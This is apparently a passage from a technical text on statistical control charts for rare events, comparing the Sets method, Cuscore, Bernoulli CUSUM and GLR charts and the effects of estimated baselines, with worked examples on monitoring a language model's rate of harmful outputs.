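One example is a car-engine plant that presses valve seats into engine heads, about 12,000 a day, with fewer than 50 poor fits per million. A badly fitted seat can destroy the engine, and inspecting every seat by hand would be expensive and probably ineffective. The investigators collected 25 badly fitted seats. No engine head had more than one, so they used the other three seats on each head for comparison, for a total of 100 seats. They compared 11 characteristics and found three that were related to poor fits.

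The insertion machine already measured two of the three characteristics on every seat, so the plant set up an automated CUSUM on a combination of them. It charted the third, a characteristic of the seat itself, separately, using regular samples of five. The plant could then watch for conditions associated with bad fits instead of waiting for more bad fits. Steiner and MacKay caution that this works only if the chosen characteristics are related to the defect rate. With only 25 defects and 11 candidate characteristics, a chance association is a real possibility, and a chart based on one would raise alarms unrelated to bad fits.

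## The Sets method and its contest with the CUSUM

The crude gap rule raises an alarm after one very short gap between events. In 1978 Rina Chen proposed a less crude rule for birth defects, which raises an alarm only after several fairly short gaps in a row. It became known as the Sets method because Chen called the healthy births between two malformed babies a set. Comparisons published over the next thirty years gave conflicting results on whether it was better than a CUSUM.

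### Several short gaps in a row

The designer picks a number of gaps, n, and a limit, T. After each event the operator looks at the last n gaps and raises the alarm if every one of them is T observations or fewer. If the rate is p, the chance that a gap is short enough is

q = 1 − (1 − p)^T

Let M_n be the mean number of events it takes to get n short gaps in a row. The operator first needs n − 1 of them, which takes M_(n−1) events on average. The next gap completes the run with probability q, and otherwise the count starts again from nothing, so

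M_n = M_(n−1) + 1 + (1 − q) × M_n

Starting from M_0 = 0, this gives

M_n = (1 − q^n) / ((1 − q) × q^n)

Dividing by p converts the answer to observations.

Karatzas (2012), in *Prospective Statistical Surveillance in Public Health*, works through Chen's example of a hospital with 400 births a month that wants to detect a sevenfold rise in a malformation and accepts one false alarm in 20 years, or 96,000 births. Chen chose T so that 99% of gaps would be short after the rise, which makes T about 0.66 of the normal average gap. If 1 baby in 10,000 normally has the malformation, the alarm goes off after three successive gaps of fewer than 6,579 births each. After the rise, a run that sets off the alarm takes about 4,088 births, or ten months. At a baseline of 5 in 10,000, the alarm requires five successive short gaps, but they take only 3.4 months.

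Chen also described a version for a whole region, in which analysts check the data at fixed intervals and the limit depends on how many gaps ended in the period. In Karatzas's example, they look at 12,000 patients every three months and accept one false alarm in 40 years. If the disease normally affects 4 in 10,000 patients and five gaps ended that quarter, they raise the alarm when all five are shorter than 1,127 patients.

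### The language model under the Sets method

With n = 5 and one false alarm per 1,000 events, the formula gives q = 0.267 and a limit of about 31,100 outputs. The table shows how long this rule takes to detect a rise, assuming that a new gap begins just as the rate rises. It also shows the delay with the best n for each size of rise, and the delay of a CUSUM that starts from zero and is tuned to each rise. All the rules have the same false-alarm rate.

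| Rate ratio | Sets with n = 5 | Sets with the best n | CUSUM from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 million outputs | 1.95 million (n = 17) | 1.2 million |
| 5 | 216,000 | 195,000 (n = 7) | 170,000 |
| 10 | 57,500 | 56,600 (n = 4) | 57,000 |

The Sets method appears to perform as well as the CUSUM when the rate rises tenfold. When the rate only doubles, the five-gap rule takes more than three times as long as the CUSUM to signal, and about 86 harmful outputs occur before the alarm.

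This is because the rule uses only whether each gap was within the limit. After a tenfold rise in the rate, about 96% of gaps are within it, so five in a row soon occur and ignoring their exact lengths loses little. After a doubling, only 46% of gaps are within the limit, compared with 27% before the rise. The chance that five given gaps are all short is then about 2%, and nearly every run of short gaps ends before it reaches five.

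The Sets method can discard a lot of evidence when a long gap interrupts a run of short ones. Suppose ten harmful outputs arrive 2,000 outputs apart, except that the fifth gap is 40,000. That is ten harmful outputs in 56,000, where the operator would expect about half of one. The Sets method does not raise the alarm, because the long gap splits the short gaps into two runs of four and neither run is long enough. A CUSUM tuned to detect a doubling of the rate raises the alarm at the ninth harmful output.

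A larger n works better for small rises because it allows a longer limit. With n = 17 the limit is about 126,000 outputs, longer than the average gap at the baseline rate. About 92% of gaps fall within it after a doubling, compared with 72% before. But this rule always needs 17 short gaps, so it takes at least 17 harmful outputs to detect even an enormous rise, unless a run of short gaps had already begun before the rise. The CUSUM tuned to a doubling needs only about ten to detect a tenfold rise. The choice of n therefore matters more than the equivalent choice for the CUSUM, and the designer has to make it without knowing how big the rise will be.

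Woodall notes that the Sets method is a special case of the runs rules that Page proposed in 1955, a year after he proposed the CUSUM. With a runs rule, an ordinary control chart also signals after several moderately bad points in a row. Champ and Woodall found in 1987 that, for charts of a normally distributed mean, such rules made the ordinary chart better at detecting small and moderate shifts, though not as good as the CUSUM.

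### Repairs to the method

Chen's first design miscalculated the false-alarm rate. It multiplied the number of stretches of n successive gaps in the 20 years by the chance that all the gaps in a stretch are short. But six short gaps in a row contain two overlapping runs of five, so the calculation counts a single alarm more than once. Kenett and Pollak published the exact formula in 1983. Karatzas shows that with n = 5 and T at 0.76 of the average gap, the true interval between false alarms is 1.75 times the approximate one.

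The mistake makes the method look slower than it needs to be. In the hospital with 5 malformations per 10,000 births, Chen's original settings give a false alarm about every 30 years, although the hospital was willing to accept one every 20. The hospital could have used a more generous limit and detected smaller rises sooner.

Chen later chose n differently. For each n, the designer fixes the false-alarm rate exactly and finds how large a rise in the event rate would give a 95% probability that n given gaps are all short. In Karatzas's version of the hospital example, the required rise is 22-fold for two gaps, 11-fold for three, 7.7-fold for four, 6.0-fold for five and 5.1-fold for six. The designer stops at the first n where adding another gap would lower the multiple by no more than 1, which gives n = 5.

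Gallus and colleagues proposed a more direct method, choosing n and T together to minimize the average delay for a given false-alarm rate. They reported in *On surveillance methods for congenital malformations* (1986) that this was a clear improvement on the original. For a sevenfold rise in the same hospital, the best rule uses three gaps instead of five. According to Karatzas's figures, it raises the alarm after an average of 3.5 malformations, compared with about 5.2 under Chen's original settings.

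None of this helps with the evidence lost when a run breaks. The Cuscore, which Wolter proposed in 1987 and Radaelli developed in 1992, addresses that problem. Each gap scores +1 if it is within the limit and −1 if it isn't, and the chart adds up the scores without ever going below zero. The alarm comes when the total reaches n. One long gap therefore costs a point instead of wiping out the whole run. If q is the chance of a short gap, the mean number of events to an alarm is

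n/(2q − 1) − (1 − q)/(2q − 1)² × [1 − ((1 − q)/q)^n]

except when q is exactly one half, where it is n(n + 1).

For detecting a doubling of the language model's rate, the best Cuscore has n = 10 and a limit of about 49,700 outputs. It raises the alarm after 33 harmful outputs on average, compared with 39 for the best Sets rule and 25 for the CUSUM, so it closes a bit less than half of the difference between those two. Unlike the CUSUM, it still treats a gap of 100 outputs between harmful ones as the same evidence as a gap of 49,000.

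Karatzas compared the Cuscore with the Sets method for the sevenfold rise in the hospital and found no difference for the rarest malformations, with baselines of 1 to 4 per 10,000. At higher baselines the Cuscore seemed faster, by about 5% at 10 per 10,000. The methods tie at low baselines because one false alarm in 20 years is one every few malformations, so the best n is 1 or 2. With n = 2, the Cuscore can only have a score of 1 when a long gap arrives, so losing one point is the same as starting again, and the two rules are identical.

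The 5% lead arises mostly because Karatzas used the same limits for both rules. At n = 3, the Cuscore reaches its alarm more easily whether or not the rate has risen. At 5 per 10,000, it gives a false alarm every 41 malformations, compared with every 48 for the Sets method. When the false-alarm rates are matched, the delays at that baseline are practically equal (3.53 malformations and 3.52), and the lead at 10 per 10,000 falls to about 1%. The Cuscore has a real advantage for small rises, but hardly any for a sevenfold rise.

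In 1990, Sitter and colleagues proposed a different system, for cancer incidence, which signals only after two Sets alarms close together. Grigg and Farewell (2004), in *A risk-adjusted Sets method for monitoring adverse medical outcomes*, adapted the refined version to medical outcomes where patients differ in risk. They give an example in which the adjusted method does better than the unadjusted one. Their companion paper, *An overview of risk‐adjusted charts* (2004), compares the Sets method with the CUSUM and two other charts, using records of cardiac surgery and of deaths under a single general practitioner.

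### Which CUSUM, and starting from where?

Most early comparisons of the Sets method with the CUSUM used a CUSUM of monthly counts. Chen (1987), in *The relative efficiency of the sets and the cusum techniques in monitoring*, ran both methods on simulated data. Chen used the settings that experts then recommended for birth defects in the monthly CUSUM, and adjusted the Sets method to give false alarms equally often. The Sets method was more efficient when the expected number of cases in the hospital or region was at most five a year, and less efficient otherwise.

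This result is fair for the charts that registries were using, but it is weak evidence about the CUSUM itself. Chen also found that below five cases a year, analysing the counts less often could make the CUSUM the better method again. This is odd, because longer batches should slow a chart down. The most likely explanation is that the recommended monthly settings were a poor fit for such low counts, and changing the interval happened to improve the fit. The Sets method also had an advantage over the monthly CUSUM because it used the exact gaps between cases.

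Radaelli made a broader claim for the Cuscore. *Using the Cuscore technique in the surveillance of rare health events* (1992) reports that, in a number of examples with matched false alarms, the Cuscore was more efficient than the Sets method and, "under conditions of practical relevance", more efficient than the CUSUM.

Woodall objects that these comparisons were mostly limited to the Poisson CUSUM, which is less effective than the Bernoulli CUSUM when the outcome of every birth is available in order. Barbujani's 1987 review includes two standing complaints about the CUSUM, that it assumes a constant birth rate and that grouping births delays the alarm, but these apply only to the Poisson version.

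The other problem was comparing the methods from the start of monitoring. The Sets method treats the first gap as though an event had just occurred, so n events can be enough for an alarm. If the rate rises later, it may do so during a gap that is already over the limit. The next event then ends that long gap, and n short gaps must follow before an alarm. Woodall calls this a slight headstart and says it makes comparisons from the start of monitoring inadequate.

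For the language model, the headstart accounts for the apparent tie at a tenfold rise. If the rate rises after a long clean stretch, the five-gap rule needs one more harmful output than the table's figure includes, and its delay becomes about 67,500 outputs. The CUSUM's figure of 57,000 is already its worst case. Averaged over the positions that a long-running chart might be in (the steady state), the delays are about 65,000 outputs for the Sets method and 55,000 for the CUSUM, so the Sets method is about 18% slower.

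The Cuscore benefits in the same way. With its best settings for a tenfold rise, it takes 54,000 outputs from the start of monitoring, which appears to beat the CUSUM, but it takes 64,000 after a long clean stretch. Comparing the charts only from the start would therefore rank them in the wrong order.

According to Sego's dissertation, *Applications of Control Charts in Medicine and Epidemiology*, many published comparisons in this literature reached misleading conclusions because they relied on unrealistic assumptions or overlooked implicit ones.

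In 2008 Sego and colleagues repeated the comparison with the Bernoulli CUSUM, testing it against the Sets method and two of its modifications under a wide variety of conditions. They measured every chart's steady-state performance and chose the charts' settings by a minimax criterion, which judges settings by their worst performance. The criterion matters because the Sets method is sensitive to n, so a designer who knows the exact size of the coming rise can make the method look much better than it would be in use.

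The Bernoulli CUSUM performed better in all but "a very few instances", and Sego and colleagues recommend it for monitoring low incidence rates. Karatzas ranks the Bernoulli CUSUM first, the Cuscore second and the Sets method third. The order is the same for a doubling of the language model's rate. According to Woodall, Sitter's version had a headstart that its designers hadn't accounted for, and its apparent advantage disappeared in the steady state, where it was no better than the ordinary Sets method at detecting a rise that comes later.

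The few exceptions do not contradict the CUSUM's optimality, which concerns the worst-case delay and not the steady-state average. But they give little reason to choose the Sets method, because its losses for small rises are much larger than any gain it could make for large ones.

### What can still be said for it

The Sets method is so simple that hospital staff can run it with a list of the gaps between events and one number to compare them with. This was a bigger advantage in 1978 than it is now, but even then the CUSUM of gaps would have needed only one subtraction and one addition per event.

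A better argument concerns rises that come and go. In 2011 Albers, in *Control charts for health care monitoring under intermittent Out-of-Control behavior*, revived Chen's idea as the MAX-chart, which takes gaps in separate groups of r and raises the alarm if the longest gap in a group is within the limit. With r = 5 and one false alarm per 1,000 events, it takes 81 events to detect a steady doubling. (His chart of the total wait for five events takes 74.)

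Albers then supposes that the rate alternates between its baseline and a much higher level, which he thinks is likely in health care because nobody can simply reset the process. In one of his cases, four-sevenths of the gaps come from periods at eight times the baseline rate, which halves the average gap. The MAX-chart needs 29.5 events to detect this change. A version that allows one long gap in each group of five, with a stricter limit for the other four, needs 20.8, although it is slower than the MAX-chart for a steady doubling (108 events).

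These are large improvements over the strict rule, but Albers doesn't compare the charts with a CUSUM. By a rough calculation, a CUSUM tuned to a steady doubling would need about 21 events to signal in the same intermittent case. That is about as good as the version built for intermittent increases, and the CUSUM is about four times as fast if the doubling is steady.

The method's strongest remaining advantage is that the designer can set the limit without a formula for the distribution of the gaps. The CUSUM's threshold depends on the baseline rate and on the assumption that every observation has the same chance of being an event. Albers instead collects a sample of past gaps, sorts them and reads off the limit. With 100 past gaps, r = 5 and the usual tolerance, the limit is the 35th shortest. This works for any distribution, provided that the gaps are independent and the future resembles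 the past. It doesn't work for a rule that judges single gaps, because that rule's limit has to be shorter than all but 1 gap in 1,000, and a sample of 100 is too small to show where that is.

Even so, a sample of 100 gaps leaves considerable uncertainty. If 40% of future gaps turn out to be shorter than the 35th shortest gap in the sample, an error of about one standard deviation, false alarms will come about twice as often as intended. For a language model with 1 harmful output in 100,000, collecting 100 gaps takes about 10 million outputs.

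## Setting the baseline from few past events

Like the Sets method, the CUSUM depends on a past record. Every threshold and delay so far assumes a known baseline rate p0, but in practice someone has to estimate p0 from the few events on record. The hospital example in *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* takes its baseline from the patients treated in the first year. According to Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, people commonly estimate the in-control distribution from a sample like this and ignore the estimation error. Their examples include the surgical chart that Steiner and colleagues published in 2000.

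### What a past record can show

If n past observations contain x events, the obvious estimate of p0 is x/n. For a rare event, x approximately follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, so the relative error of the estimate is roughly 1/√x. This error depends on the number of events, however many observations it took to collect them, so it is about the same for ten harmful outputs in a million as for ten defective parts in a thousand.

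With ten events, the 95% confidence interval for the baseline runs from 0.48 to 1.84 times the estimate. With 100 events it runs from 0.81 to 1.22 times, and with 1,000 events from 0.94 to 1.06 times. The language model would need about 100 million outputs to produce 1,000 events.

A record with no events gives only an upper limit on the baseline rate. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n observations is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np), which falls to about 5% when np is 3. So with 95% confidence the rate is below 3/n. For 300,000 outputs with no events, that limit is 1 in 100,000, but a rate of 1 in 10 million fits the record even better. The estimate x/n is zero, which can't be used to design a chart because a doubled rate would also be zero.

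To avoid this problem, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *The Effect of Parameter Estimation on Upper‐sided Bernoulli Cumulative Sum Charts*, recommend a Bayes estimator, which combines the record with practitioners' prior beliefs about the event rate. A simple version adds a imaginary events and b imaginary observations to the x events and n observations on record, so the estimate is (x + a)/(n + b). If the operator sets a = 1 and b = 100,000, the estimate after 300,000 outputs without an event is 0.25 per 100,000. If the operator holds the same belief less firmly and sets a = 0.5 and b = 50,000, the estimate is 0.14 per 100,000. The estimate is always usable, but with so little data it depends heavily on how firmly the operator held the prior belief.

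### How a wrong baseline affects the chart

Suppose the operator assumes a baseline of 1 in 100,000, tunes the chart to a doubling, and sets the threshold at about 8 to get one false alarm per 100 million outputs. The diffusion formulas, adapted to a true rate that differs from the assumed one, give these results:

| True baseline per 100,000 | Mean distance between false alarms | Mean delay after the true rate doubles |
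|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.2 billion | 5.7 million |
| 0.9 | 310 million | 1.7 million |
| 1.0 | 100 million | 1.2 million |
| 1.1 | 39 million | 950,000 |
| 1.3 | 9.5 million | 650,000 |
| 1.5 | 3.8 million | 490,000 |

If the true baseline is 30% above the estimate, the in-control ARL drops from 1,000 expected baseline events to about 95 (counted at the assumed rate). If it is 10% above, false alarms are two and a half times as frequent. The chart is this sensitive because its statistic falls so slowly on average while the process is in control, by 0.44 per 100,000 outputs if the assumed baseline is right and by only 0.14 if the true baseline is 30% higher.

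Errors of this size are common with short records. If the true baseline rate produces an average of ten harmful outputs over the length of the record, there is a 22% chance that the record contains seven or fewer. In that case, the true rate is at least 43% higher than the estimate.

Overestimating the baseline makes the chart slow to signal. With a true baseline of 0.7, about 80 harmful outputs occur between a doubling of the rate and the alarm, compared with 25 when the assumed baseline is right. An operator might never discover this error, because years without an alarm could also mean that the rate has not risen.

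A chart tuned to a larger rise is less affected by error in the baseline estimate. If the true baseline is 30% above the estimate, a chart tuned to a tenfold rise still has about 30 million outputs between false alarms. The crude gap rule is affected even less, with 59 million outputs between false alarms, because its false-alarm rate grows only with the square of the event rate.

That agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that estimation error affects the Bernoulli CUSUM more than a geometric chart that judges each gap separately. *Head to Head Comparative Study of Control Charts* reaches the opposite conclusion for the standard chart types, where estimation error affects the Shewhart chart more than the CUSUM. The shape of the data probably explains the difference. On a chart of measurements with a bell-shaped distribution, the alarm limit is far out in a thin tail, where a small error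 in the mean greatly changes the probability of an alarm. The probability of a very short gap is proportional to the event rate, so an error in the rate changes it only by the same proportion.

### How many past events are enough

Zhang, Megahed and Woodall (2014) studied this problem for the chart of waiting times in *Exponential CUSUM Charts with Estimated Control Limits*. Woodall and Driscoll (2016) reprint some of the results in *Some Recent Results on Monitoring the Rate of a Rare Event*. Each chart was designed to give a false alarm every 500 events on average. The table shows the mean in-control ARL across charts with different past records, with the standard deviation in brackets.

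| Past events | Tuned to a 25% rise | Tuned to a doubling | Tuned to a fivefold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10,741 (213,171) | 1,157 (2,562) | 643 (474) |
| 500 | 611 (403) | 539 (197) | 512 (102) |
| 10,000 | 505 (61) | 502 (39) | 501 (22) |
| 100,000 | 501 (19) | 500 (12) | 500 (7) |

The mean ARL is misleading because a few charts with extremely long ARLs pull it up. With 50 past events and a chart tuned to detect a doubling of the rate, the mean is more than twice the target, yet roughly half of such charts fall short of the target. This happens because overestimating the baseline lengthens the ARL by a much larger factor than underestimating it shortens the ARL. Gandy and Kvaløy point out that correcting the threshold so that the mean hits the target therefore moves the threshold in the wrong direction and produces more charts with frequent false alarms. An operator usually estimates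 the baseline once and runs the chart on that estimate for a long time, so the performance of that particular chart matters, not the average over all possible estimates.

The standard deviation falls slowly as the number of past events grows. For a doubling, reducing it to 8% of the target takes 10,000 past events, or a billion outputs at the language model's baseline. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the past sample must be "quite large", and Lee and colleagues call the size needed for the Bernoulli chart "often unrealistic". One published recommendation for charts of rare defects is to use 24 past events, which Woodall and Driscoll consider inadequate.

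An operator could accept less precision. By the diffusion formulas, about 370 past events give a 90% chance that false alarms will be no more than twice as frequent as intended. Finding that many events would still require someone to check 37 million outputs before monitoring starts. When the required record is impractically long, Lee and colleagues advise looking for a continuous measurement to monitor instead, as Steiner and MacKay did with the valve seats.

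### Choosing a tolerable rate instead

The operator can set p0 by policy instead of estimating it. If the organisation decides that 1 harmful output in 100,000 is tolerable, the designer sets p0 to that rate and p1 to a rate that would require action. The threshold then has no estimation error. If the true rate is already 1.5 per 100,000, the chart will fairly soon raise a correct alarm. Crowder's design for the Sandia part also started from an acceptable failure rate instead of an estimated one.

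However, the chart may miss a real deterioration that leaves the rate at or below the tolerable one. Suppose the language model actually produces 0.5 harmful outputs per 100,000, and a faulty update doubles that to the tolerable rate of 1 per 100,000. At that rate, the chart takes an average of 100 million outputs to raise an alarm. This is fine if the operator only needs to know whether the rate is acceptable, but too slow if they need to find out quickly that an update broke something.

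### A threshold with a safety margin

Gandy and Kvaløy keep the estimated baseline but raise the threshold enough to protect against most of the errors the estimate might contain. In their bootstrap method, the designer treats the estimate as the true rate, simulates many past records from it, and re-estimates the baseline from each. The designer then calculates how far the threshold based on each new estimate falls short of the one the chart would need at the rate used in the simulation. Raising the original threshold by enough to cover the shortfall in 90% of the simulations gives a chart that meets its false-alarm target in about 90% of applications.

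They tested this on normally distributed data with a target average of 100 observations between false alarms. Without the margin, only about half the charts met the target, and when the baseline was estimated from 50 past observations, more than a fifth averaged fewer than 50 observations between false alarms. With the margin, 90% of the charts met the target, and the detection delay increased only slightly.

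For exponential waiting times, the method is exact apart from simulation error, because the relative error of the estimate has the same distribution at every baseline. With 100 past events, there is a 10% chance that the true baseline is more than 13% above the estimate, so a designer can skip the simulation and choose a threshold that would give the required ARL at a baseline 13% above the estimate. The next table applies this shortcut to the language model, with k set to detect a doubling of the rate. The delays assume that the estimate is correct.

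| Past harmful outputs | Threshold | Mean delay after a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31.4 | 5.4 million |
| 30 | 13.8 | 2.3 million |
| 100 | 10.4 | 1.7 million |
| 1,000 | 8.6 | 1.3 million |
| (baseline known) | 8.0 | 1.2 million |

The added delay is small with 1,000 past events and tolerable with 100. With ten, the chart takes about 109 harmful outputs to detect a doubling of the rate. Raising k as well as the threshold shortens that delay to about 4.4 million outputs, which is still more than three times the delay with a known baseline. The small increase in delay that Gandy and Kvaløy found therefore doesn't carry over to rare events with short records.

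The margin also accounts only for chance variation in the past sample. When Gandy and Kvaløy simulated past records from a normal distribution although the data were exponential, the guarantee failed. Drawing the simulated records from the actual past observations worked much better, especially when there were 500 past observations. If harmful outputs come in clusters, drawing them one at a time would break up the clusters and make the record look more informative than it is, so the operator would do better to draw all the outputs from a day or a user together.

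*Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* (2024) describes a way to check a design for both kinds of error. The designer simulates a past record from a known model, fits a baseline to it (with the wrong kind of model, if testing the effect of that mistake), and runs the resulting chart many times on new data from the known model. Repeating this with many simulated past records shows how much the false-alarm rate varies.

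### Charts that learn the baseline as they run

Some charts need no past record. In *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, Ross, Tasoulis and Adams compare the earlier part of the stream with the later part, at every possible dividing point. If t observations contain s events and the rate hasn't changed, every arrangement of those events is equally likely. The chance that exactly j of them fall in the first m observations is therefore

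C(s, j) × C(t − s, m − j) / C(t, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The rate doesn't appear in the formula, so the test works without knowing it. The chart smooths the results across dividing points and raises an alarm when the strongest evidence of a rise passes a threshold.

Suppose the language model produces ten harmful outputs in its first million and six in the next 200,000. If the operator knew that the baseline was 1 in 100,000, the chance of six or more in the second stretch without a rise in the rate would be 1.7%. If the operator has to estimate the baseline from the first million outputs, the chance is 3.8%. The six events are then weaker evidence of a rise, because the first million may have contained unusually few harmful outputs.

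The learning chart does well once it has enough history. Ross and his co-authors allowed a false alarm about every 500 observations and raised the rate from 10% to 20%. When the rise came after 300 observations, which would contain about 30 events, the learning chart took 55.6 observations to detect it, compared with 43.9 for a CUSUM designed with both rates correct. When the rise came after only 50 observations, or about five events, the learning chart took 163. The language model would produce about 30 events in 3 million outputs and five in 500,000. Its operator wants far fewer false alarms per event, though, so the chart might need a longer history.

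They also tested a CUSUM with a wrong baseline and found it much slower than the learning chart. It took 497 observations to detect the early rise from 10% to 20%. They describe the error as small, but the CUSUM assumed a baseline of 20%, twice the true one. It therefore treated the raised rate as normal, and it was designed to signal only about once every 500 observations at that rate. The test shows that a badly wrong baseline is worse than none, but not that a learning chart beats a CUSUM with a moderately good estimate.

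The published thresholds would also need recalculating for rare events, because they come from simulations at a rate of 50% and make the chart too cautious at low rates. At a baseline of 1%, a chart meant to give a false alarm every 500 observations on average gives one every 971, and the discrepancy is larger at lower baselines. A designer could instead base the thresholds on the relative lengths of the gaps between events, because doubling the rate halves all the gaps but leaves their ratios unchanged.

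This line of work goes back at least to Bell, Gordon and Pollak (1994), in *An efficient nonparametric detection scheme and its application to surveillance*, who applied their scheme to yes/no data with an unknown baseline. More recently, *Sequential Change Detection under Markov Setup with Unknown Pre-change and Post-change Distributions* (2025) estimates the in-control distribution from data within a CUSUM-type test. But many new methods still take the baseline as given. *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026), for example, learns the distribution after the change but assumes complete knowledge of the one before it. (Vaccine safety has its own conditional test, which allows for the limited historical data.)

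If a chart's baseline is continually re-estimated, a slow rise may become part of the baseline and go undetected. Suppose the rate of harmful outputs grows by 1% with every million outputs, so that it doubles after 70 million, and the operator re-estimates the baseline from the latest 10 million. Those outputs are on average 5 million outputs old, so the estimate is never more than about 5% below the current rate, and a chart tuned to a doubling has almost nothing to detect. Averaging over the whole history is better but still hides much of the rise. By the time the rate has doubled to 2 per 100,000, the average is 1.44 per 100,000, so the current rate is only 39% above the estimated baseline.

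A learning chart also can't detect a rate that was too high from the start. An operator with little history could use a learning chart to catch sudden rises and a CUSUM with a fixed tolerable rate to catch slow rises or an initial rate that is already too high. Together, the two charts would give more false alarms than either alone, so each would need a somewhat higher threshold.

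## Charts for a rise of unknown size

Even with the right baseline, a CUSUM's designer has to choose a design rate p1, and the true rate after the rise may be much lower or higher. The table shows how much a wrong choice of p1 worsens detection for the language model. Each chart starts at zero and gives one false alarm per 100 million outputs.

| Chart tuned to | Break-even rate per 100,000 | Mean delay, doubling | Mean delay, fivefold rise | Mean delay, tenfold rise |
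|---|---|---|---|---|
| a doubling | 1.44 | 1.2 million | 230,000 | 97,000 |
| a fivefold rise | 2.49 | 2.3 million | 170,000 | 62,000 |
| a tenfold rise | 3.91 | 4.4 million | 200,000 | 57,000 |

If the rate only doubles, a chart tuned to a tenfold rise lets about 88 harmful outputs through before the alarm, compared with 25 for a chart tuned to a doubling. The opposite mistake delays detection less, since a chart tuned to a doubling needs about four more harmful outputs than necessary to detect a tenfold rise.

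The break-even rate explains the difference. It is the chart's k, the true rate above which the chart tends to climb, and as a multiple of the baseline it is

(R1 − 1) / ln(R1)

where R1 is the rate ratio the chart is tuned to. For a tenfold design this is 3.91, so even after the rate has tripled the chart still falls on average. *CGR-CUSUM* arrives at the same limit for hospital survival data. Its approximate formula for the delay of a CUSUM with a fixed design ratio has a solution only when the true ratio is above this value.

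### Estimating the new rate from the data

The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) chart avoids the guess by estimating the new rate as it goes. After each observation it considers every possible starting point ν for the rise. Suppose there are w observations from ν up to now, and x of them are events. The chart then does three things:

1. It estimates the new rate as p̂ = x/w, or as p0 if x/w is lower than that.
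2. It calculates the log-likelihood ratio for a rise to that rate, which is x ln(p̂/p0) + (w − x) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p0)).
3. It takes the largest of these values over all ν, and raises the alarm if that reaches a threshold.

A CUSUM does the same with p̂ fixed at p1. (Vaccine-safety monitors use the maximised ratio with a fixed start, so they don't search over ν.) When events are rare, the formula in the second step is very nearly

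x ln(x/λ) − x + λ

where λ = w × p0 is the number of events expected in the stretch at the baseline rate.

Suppose the language model produces five harmful outputs, separated by gaps of 200,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 10,000 outputs. At the fifth, the chart compares these stretches:

| Stretch begins at | Harmful outputs | Length | Estimated rate per 100,000 | Log-likelihood ratio | The same with the estimate capped at 10 |
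|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first harmful output | 5 | 260,000 | 1.9 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| second | 4 | 60,000 | 6.7 | 4.19 | 4.19 |
| third | 3 | 40,000 | 7.5 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| fourth | 2 | 10,000 | 20 | 4.09 | 3.71 |
| fifth | 1 | 1 | 100,000 | 11.51 | 2.30 |

With the cap, the best explanation is that the rate rose to 6.7 per 100,000 at the second harmful output. Unlike a CUSUM, the chart therefore estimates the size of the rise as well as its time. But the size estimate at an alarm tends to be too high, because the chart selects the stretch that looks worst.

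The table lists only stretches that begin at an event, because dropping a clean observation from the start of a stretch raises the estimated rate and strengthens the evidence. The statistic can reach a new high only at an event, so *CGR-CUSUM* saves computing time by calculating its chart only when an implant fails.

The shortcut needs far fewer calculations when events are rare. Searching every starting point after every output would take about 50 trillion calculations for the first 10 million outputs. Those outputs contain about 100 harmful ones, so the shortcut needs only about 5,000. But the number of calculations still grows with the square of the number of events, whereas a CUSUM needs one update per event.

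A designer can also limit the search to recent starting points. *A binomial GLR control chart for monitoring a proportion* (Huang, Reynolds and Wang, 2012) uses a moving window of past samples. The window has to be longer than the delay in detecting the smallest rise that matters. For a doubling of the language model's rate, that means several million outputs.

### Why the estimate needs a cap

The last row of the example shows a serious problem at low rates. A stretch of a single harmful output has an estimated rate of 100%, and its log-likelihood ratio is ln(100,000), or 11.5. Unless the threshold is higher than that, every harmful output raises an alarm.

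Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because two harmful outputs close together also imply an enormous rate. By a rough calculation, an uncapped chart would need a threshold of about 13.6 to meet the operator's tolerance. Pairs of harmful outputs within about 80 outputs of each other would cause about four-fifths of its false alarms. Slow, steady evidence would also have to reach this high threshold, so the chart would take roughly 3.2 million outputs to detect a doubling of the rate.

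The dissertation *GLR Control Charts for Monitoring a Proportion* (2011) puts a constant upper bound on the estimated shift in its Bernoulli GLR chart. The stated reason is that an estimate of 100% puts the logarithm of zero into the formula, which leaves the statistic undefined. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the bound's effect on the threshold is at least as good a reason. *The Generalized Likelihood Ratio Chart for Monitoring a Proportion with Autocorrelation* (2015) and *GLR Control Charts for Monitoring Correlated Binary Processes* also cap the estimate, for yes/no data in which each result depends on the one before.

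With a cap at ten times the baseline, a large-sample approximation gives a threshold of about 8.4 for the language model. The chart then raises an alarm at ten harmful outputs within about 190,000, 20 within 680,000 or 40 within 1.9 million. On a graph of events against window length, these limits form a curve, whereas a CUSUM's limits form a straight line. (The conference abstract *New CUSUM Charts, the GLR Procedure and the Parabolic Mask* (2023) describes a "step CUSUM", which combines Wald's test with a repeated significance test and does quite well over a wide range.)

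The cap delays the alarm only slightly when the rise is larger than the cap. After a hundredfold rise, the capped chart can raise the alarm at the fourth harmful output, compared with the third for a CUSUM designed for that rise.

Even the capped chart is slow to detect small rises, because it applies one threshold to all candidate rates. At the same log-likelihood threshold, a CUSUM tuned to a tenfold rise gives about 13 times as many false alarms as one tuned to a doubling. The GLR statistic is always at least as large as either CUSUM, so its threshold must be high enough to limit false alarms from the tenfold CUSUM, which is much higher than a CUSUM tuned to a doubling needs.

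### How GLR charts compare with CUSUMs

Huang and colleagues designed their binomial GLR chart to detect a wide range of rises. It has only two settings to choose, the window and the threshold. The 2011 dissertation reports that, in steady state, the binomial version was at least as good overall as the widely used binomial charts. The Bernoulli version did better overall than its competitors, "especially for detecting small shifts".

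A chart can have the best overall performance, averaged over many sizes of rise, without being the best at any of them. The finding about small shifts is consistent with the language model example, because a GLR chart can be good at detecting small rises compared with CUSUMs designed for larger ones. In that example, the capped GLR chart takes about 1.9 million outputs to detect a doubling. The CUSUM tuned to a doubling takes 1.2 million, but those tuned to fivefold and tenfold rises take 2.3 and 4.4 million.

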